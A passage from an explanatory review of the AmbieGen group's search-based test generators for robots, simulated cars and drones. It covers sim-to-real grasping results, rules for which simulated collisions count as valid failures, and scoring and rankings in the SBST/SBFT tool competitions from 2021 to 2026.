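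The team then trained each network further on images from its failures and near-failures and ran those scenes again. More than 99% passed. In the few that still failed, the arm shook before putting a box down, or the boxes lay too close together for the fingers to fit between them. More training on images would not fix the second problem. The 99% is a weak measure of improvement because the networks had just trained on images of the same scenes. A new search against each retrained network, like the one ANYbotics ran against its newer algorithm, would be more convincing.

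The check on real images is stronger. The team photographed and labelled about 100 scenes per case in the actual production environments, and measured mean average precision:

| Training | Tested on | Suction | Fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulated scenes | all real images | 0.911 | 0.723 |
| The same, plus failure scenes | all real images | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Real images only | a fifth of them | 0.806 | 0.755 |
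| Random simulated scenes, then real images | a fifth of them | 0.936 | 0.871 |
| The same, plus failure scenes, then real images | a fifth of them | 0.948 | 0.892 |

Starting in simulation clearly helped. A network trained this way beat one trained on real images alone, and it needed 6 to 12 passes through the real images instead of 26. The abstract gives the figure as fewer than ten, which is true only for suction. It is less certain how much the failure scenes contributed. They raised the score for fingers by ten points before any training on real images, but once the network had also trained on those, the gain was only one or two points for either fingers or suction. A fifth of the 100 images, about 20, is too few to settle a difference that small. Humeniuk and colleagues also did not retrain a network on failures from random generation and test it on real images, so the value of the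 evolutionary search for this purpose remains open.

This answers the simulation-to-reality objection for one component, since a network that learned to find boxes in simulated images can find them in real ones. The team left tests on the real robot for future work, so the study doesn't show whether the physical arm would drop the boxes that the simulated arm dropped. The simulation also lacked the real camera's fisheye effect, which distorts the outlines of the taller boxes in the finger case. The engineers at Sycodal blamed this distortion for the lower scores in that case. They suggested adding it to the virtual camera or reducing it in the real one.

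### Deciding which collisions count

AmbieGen's roads are empty, so no other driver can be at fault when the car leaves its lane. Fault is harder to assign in traffic, because a second car can always cause a crash by swerving into the first at close range. Testers learn nothing about the software under test from such a crash. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa, Ben Braiek, Bennaceur and Khomh, 2026) addresses this problem on a simulated two-lane highway with one adversary car.

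They count a collision as a valid failure only if the adversary left the tested car enough room to react. When the adversary is ahead in the same lane, the required gap is

d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2b + v_f · τ + d_min

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l that of the leading car, b = 5 m/s² the hardest braking of either, τ = 0.2 s the reaction time, and d_min = 5 m a fixed margin. If both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the gap must be at least 10 metres. If the adversary is doing only 20 m/s, it must be 32.5 metres, because the car behind needs longer to stop. A similar formula sets the sideways distance.

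A program checks the record of each collision against rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. It discards the collision if the adversary cut in or braked in front of the tested car without the required gap, or accelerated behind it in the same lane. The remaining collisions are valid, such as those in which the tested car failed to slow down for an adversary that braked at a safe distance, or changed lanes into a car right beside it.

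The rules draw on ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving, but the thresholds are debatable. Ten metres at 90 km/h is a gap of 0.4 seconds, but human drivers commonly learn to leave two seconds. Many people would call that cut-in reckless, even though a computer reacts faster than a person. The rules can also be too strict. Read literally, they discard a collision if the adversary accelerated behind the tested car at any earlier moment, even if that was unrelated to the crash.

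Dynasto then searches in two steps, with a total budget of 4,000 simulated runs. In the first 3,000, an adversary learns by reinforcement learning when to change lanes, speed up or slow down. It earns a small reward for getting dangerously close and 30 points for a valid collision, and it loses points for an invalid one in proportion to how far the gap fell short. In the other 1,000 runs, an evolutionary search replays the adversary's recorded actions while varying the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds of both cars. Only the tested car still reacts live. A manoeuvre that caused a crash from one starting position may cause a different crash from another.

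Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving controllers and repeated each experiment at least ten times. Dynasto found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learning adversary on its own. The choice of reward also mattered, since an earlier reinforcement-learning adversary that earned the same reward for every collision found fewer valid failures than a plain evolutionary search over fixed sequences of actions. Training the adversary and searching for starting conditions at the same time sometimes found more failures, but the results varied more from run to run.

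To see how many different problems they had found, the team reduced each collision to a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped similar sequences. About 200 distinct failures per controller fell into about 12 patterns. Most involved a careless lane change by the tested car or a failure to brake. Replacing the evolutionary search in the second step with random sampling did not significantly reduce the number of patterns, although the evolutionary version found 31% more failures for one controller. RIGAA also found more failures in the same time, with no clear gain in variety.

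Humeniuk and colleagues acknowledge that they used a two-dimensional simulator and only two cars, and they plan to try the method in more realistic simulators such as CARLA. The controllers they tested were also small research networks, far from commercial software. These networks had trained for 8,000 steps and received the exact position and speed of both cars, so their failures are weak evidence of how a system that has to find the other car with a camera would perform.

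## Results in the tool competitions

From 2021 to 2024, a workshop on search-based testing held an annual competition between programs that generate roads for simulated cars, and the Montréal group entered every year. The organisers came from other universities and ran all the entries under the same rules, so the results are a useful check on the group's own experiments.

Each entry submits roads on a map 200 metres square, and the organisers' software simulates a drive along every valid one. A failure counts when the car leaves its lane by more than a set tolerance, and each entry has a few hours to cause as many different failures as possible. The group's 2021 entry, SWAT, joined random road segments without evolutionary search. In *SBST Tool Competition 2021*, Panichella, Gambi and colleagues (2021) report that more than 95% of SWAT's roads were valid but few caused a failure.

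### How the organisers score diversity

To reward variety, the organisers of the 2022 competition sorted failures into a grid of ten by ten cells, as Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues explain in *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (2022). Many failures can share one cause. A car that runs wide on sharp left bends, for example, may fail on a hundred roads, but the developer learns about only one weakness. One axis of the grid is the number of directions the road covers, counted in 36 sectors of 10 degrees each. The other is the standard deviation of the car's steering angle, which is higher when the car swerves. The organisers measure both on only the 60 metres of road around the point where the car left its lane, since the rest of the road may have had nothing to do with the failure.

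Failures with similar values fall in the same cell, and each cell counts only once for a tool. A tool's diversity is the number of cells it fills divided by the number that all the tools fill together. If the tools together fill 40 cells and one of them fills 20, that tool's diversity is 0.5.

### AmbieGen's win in 2022

Six tools competed in 2022. Each had an hour to generate roads and two hours of simulated driving, and the organisers ran each one ten times per driving agent. They combined three measures:

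score = 0.6 × diversity + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.2 × validity

Efficiency is the number of roads generated per unit of time, rescaled so that the slowest run gets 0 and the fastest gets 1. Validity is the share of generated roads that are valid. On BeamNG.AI, AmbieGen had a diversity of 0.585 and a validity of 0.966, according to Humeniuk and colleagues, but an efficiency of only about 0.005. After weighting, the organisers' figures are 0.350 + 0.001 + 0.193 = 0.544. (Multiplying 0.585 by 0.6 gives 0.351, a difference due to rounding.)

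| Tool | Points for diversity | Points for efficiency | Points for validity | Score on BeamNG.AI | Score on Dave-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 0.350 | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.544 | 0.333 |
| WOGAN | 0.276 | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.514 | 0.262 |
| FreneticV | 0.246 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.302 |
| GenRL | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.237 | 0.211 |
| EvoMBT | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.200 |
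| AdaFrenetic | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.044 |

The three columns of points are for BeamNG.AI. AmbieGen came first with both agents, but its lead over WOGAN on BeamNG.AI depended on how the three measures were weighted. WOGAN, which uses a neural network to propose roads, generated about 2,600 roads in 3% of the permitted time, although more than half were invalid. With equal weights, WOGAN would have led on this agent with 0.55 to AmbieGen's 0.52. The organisers gave diversity the most weight because triggering failures is the main goal of testing, and AmbieGen led on diversity with both agents. Points for validity were much easier to get, and EvoMBT's entire score of 0.200 on Dave-2 came from producing valid roads.

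AmbieGen found 90.4 failures per run on BeamNG.AI and 15.3 on Dave-2 in the competition. In the group's own two-hour experiment, it had found only 14 on BeamNG.AI. The competition allowed a separate hour for generation, and AmbieGen produced 495 valid roads, compared with 138 in the experiment. About 18% of the roads caused failures in the competition, compared with 10% in the experiment. Humeniuk and colleagues attribute the difference to the evaluation settings.

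### The comparison of 90 failures with 44

After the win, Humeniuk and colleagues submitted AmbieGen for a Human-Competitive award, which honours results of evolutionary computation that match or beat human work. They wrote in their submission that AmbieGen revealed 90 failures on average, compared with 44 for FreneticV, the "next best performing tool".

This is misleading, because Gambi and colleagues report that WOGAN triggered the most failures on BeamNG.AI, more than AmbieGen did. FreneticV was not next best by score on that agent either, since WOGAN came second and FreneticV third. The submission also compares AmbieGen's diversity of 0.35 with 0.276 for the next best tool. That second figure belongs to WOGAN, so the "next best" tool changes from one comparison to the other. (Both figures are the weighted points, not the raw diversity.)

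In the organisers' results, the failures AmbieGen found covered more of the grid than WOGAN's, many of which resembled one another. On Dave-2, AmbieGen found the most failures and the most diverse ones.

### Second place in 2023 and 2024

In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) dropped efficiency and validity from the score. They also added two features to the grid, the sharpest curvature of the road and the car's average position in the lane, which raised the number of cells to 10,000. A tool's score is now the share of filled cells it reaches in an average run, added up over the two agents. A cell counts as filled if any tool reaches it in any run, so even the winner reaches only a small share of the filled cells in one run.

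CRAG, by Paolo Arcaini and Ahmet Cetinkaya, won with 0.222. It works through combinations of segment lengths and curvatures systematically. RIGAA, the group's tool that seeds its search with roads from a trained agent, came second of six with 0.151, well ahead of WOGAN with 0.070. (The ranking table also splits the scores by agent, but its two columns appear to be swapped. It credits WOGAN with most of its score on Dave-2, where WOGAN averaged 0.4 failures. This does not affect the totals.)

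CRAG also found more failures from fewer roads. On BeamNG.AI, about 16 of every 100 valid roads from CRAG caused a failure, compared with 10 from RIGAA.

Only three tools entered in 2024. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, attribute the drop to a new track for drones. They kept the grid for half the score and based the other half on clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar failures without fixed cell boundaries. A tool earned credit for the share of clusters it reached and for spreading its failures evenly among them. The final score was the average over the two agents.

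| Year | Tool | Failures on BeamNG.AI | Failures on Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| 2023 | RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| 2024 | CRAG | 41.2 | 16.8 | 0.41 |
| 2024 | AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| 2024 | OptAngle | 167.2 | 3.0 | 0.13 |

AmbieGenVAE, which searches a latent space, had the highest diversity score on BeamNG.AI, with 0.30 to CRAG's 0.29. CRAG won overall because it scored 0.54 on Dave-2, compared with 0.18 for AmbieGenVAE. OptAngle would have ranked first on BeamNG.AI by number of failures, with more than three times as many as either rival, but it came last on diversity.

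The organisers kept the 2023 test set-up and simulator version, so the failure counts of the two years are roughly comparable. Compared with RIGAA, AmbieGenVAE found about 60% more failures on BeamNG.AI but only about half as many on Dave-2. Humeniuk and Khomh (2024), in *AmbieGenVAE at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*, leave improving performance on Dave-2 to future work. Part of the reason for the weaker result may be that the autoencoder learned from roads with very sharp bends. These are hard for a car at 70 km/h, but Dave-2 drove at no more than 25 km/h and may fail for other reasons, such as misreading an image.

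No later edition has compared road generators. The car track switched to regression testing, rechecking a system after a change. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) asked for tools that select which existing tests to rerun, and received one entry. The 2026 edition focuses on the order in which to run the tests, according to SBFT's *Tool Competitions* page.

### Placing obstacles for drones

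The drone track began in 2024 and tested PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. A simulated drone flies a set route, and each entry may put up to four boxes in its way. The boxes must be taller than the drone's flight height and leave it a way through. A test fails if the drone hits a box or comes within 1.5 metres of one. Each entry could simulate 200 flights for each of six routes, according to Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*.

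AmbieGen used the path planner RRT* as its surrogate model, much as it had used A* for the robot. RRT* grows a tree of collision-free paths from the starting point and keeps rerouting the branches to shorten them. AmbieGen's evolutionary search moved and resized the boxes to make the planned path longer, and the tool prioritized layouts with long paths for simulation.

The organisers simulated 20 randomly chosen tests per route, five times each. A flight earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 metres of a box, 2 points within 1 metre and 1 point within 1.5 metres. Each test then scored

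10 × average points / (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes)

The organisers wanted simple tests, so a test scored lower for using more boxes. If the drone touches a box on every five-minute flight, a test with two boxes scores 50 / (4 × 5) = 2.5, and one with four boxes scores 50 / (16 × 5), or about 0.63. The organisers also reduced the score of any set with nearly identical flight paths.

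AmbieGen came fifth of seven tools with 18.47 points, counting Surrealist, which the organisers ran as a baseline. WOGAN-UAV won with 53.69, followed by TUMB with 52.00, CAMBA with 41.11 and DeepHyperion-UAV with 21.31. AmbieGen was one of only three tools to find failures on all six routes, but it scored between 0.86 and 2.82 on five of them. It scored 10.07 on the sixth, mostly because it submitted 151 tests for that route. About three quarters of those points came from tests the organisers did not simulate, each of which they gave half the average score of the simulated tests.

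The surrogate's goal was poorly suited to this scoring, because a long detour can keep the drone well clear of the boxes and also lengthens the flight, which lowers the score. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), Shrinah, Bennett and Eder rescored the entries on three of the routes. Only 21 of the 60 AmbieGen tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box on average, although entrants were supposed to submit tests that had already failed. Some of the others may have failed by chance the first time, because simulated flights vary from run to run.

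Shrinah and colleagues trained a neural network on about 2,700 simulated flights to predict how close the drone will come to a box, which is what the competition rewards. Under the 2024 rules, their tool scores 57.80 on the three routes, against 4.90 for AmbieGen. Their tool had clear advantages, because they could study the routes and scoring in advance and the training flights did not count towards the limit of 200. Even so, the gap suggests closeness is a much better target for a surrogate than path length.

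### The drone track in 2025 and 2026

Humeniuk joined the organisers of the drone track in 2025. The track ran at two venues that year, the SBFT workshop and ICST, a conference on software testing. Five tools entered, two at the workshop (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, *SBFT tool competition 2025*, 2025) and three at the conference (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, *ICST tool competition 2025*, 2025). Both venues used three routes and ranked the tools on failures and diversity. Entrants now chose their own best 20 tests and got no credit for any others, which removed the reward for submitting large numbers.

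Shrinah and Eder's tool, the overall winner at both venues, generates obstacles pseudo-randomly instead of evolving them. It tries them in a simplified simulator about ten times faster than the full one and runs only the promising layouts in full, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). This fits the AmbieGen group's own road experiments, in which a surrogate identified difficult roads even among random ones, so a good surrogate may matter more than the search method.

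ICST also lists Humeniuk as a co-author on both 2026 reports. The 2026 rules gave half the weight to failures, a quarter to variety in the obstacle layouts and a quarter to variety in the flight paths. Intelligent-UAV-Gen was the best of the 2026 entrants in the recalculation by Shrinah and colleagues. The drone came too close to a box in 43 of its 56 evaluated tests, compared with 21 of 60 for TLQD, but TLQD produced by far the most varied flight paths on every route.

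Shrinah and colleagues' own tool had the most varied obstacle layouts on all three routes, yet it came third or fourth out of four for variety in the flight paths. AmbieGen may have the same problem, because its novelty objective compares only the scenarios and not how the system behaves in them.

### What the rankings can show

A diversity score depends on which tools take part. AmbieGen's 0.585 in 2022 means that it filled 58.5% of the cells that the six entrants reached, not 58.5% of all the ways in which BeamNG.AI can fail. A seventh tool that reached new cells would have lowered AmbieGen's score. The scoring also changed every year, the set-up changed between 2022 and 2023, and RIGAA and AmbieGen never competed against each other. RIGAA's 30 failures in 2023 therefore don't show that it was worse than AmbieGen, which found 90 in 2022.

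The organisers ran each tool ten times per agent in 2022, but only five or six times in 2023 and six in 2024. So few runs are enough to separate CRAG's 16.8 failures on Dave-2 from AmbieGenVAE's 2.3, but not to show a meaningful difference between 0.30 and 0.29 on BeamNG.AI. Gambi and colleagues write that deciding which test generator is objectively best "remains an open challenge", and they conclude that evaluating such tools is still an unsolved problem.

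The driving conditions were also limited to flat, empty roads in sunny weather. A generator that is good at finding awkward bends may have no advantage when rain, a hill or a parked van makes driving difficult.

The two agents were also held to different standards of failure. BeamNG.AI, which knows the whole road in advance, drove at up to 70 km/h with a tolerance of 85%. Dave-2 drove at half that speed or less with a tolerance of 10%. The organisers set the stricter limit for Dave-2 to make up for its low speed, so the much higher number of failures found on BeamNG.AI doesn't show that it drives worse. The Dave-2 results are more useful to an engineer whose car steers by camera. AmbieGen led on Dave-2 in 2022, and CRAG led in both later years.
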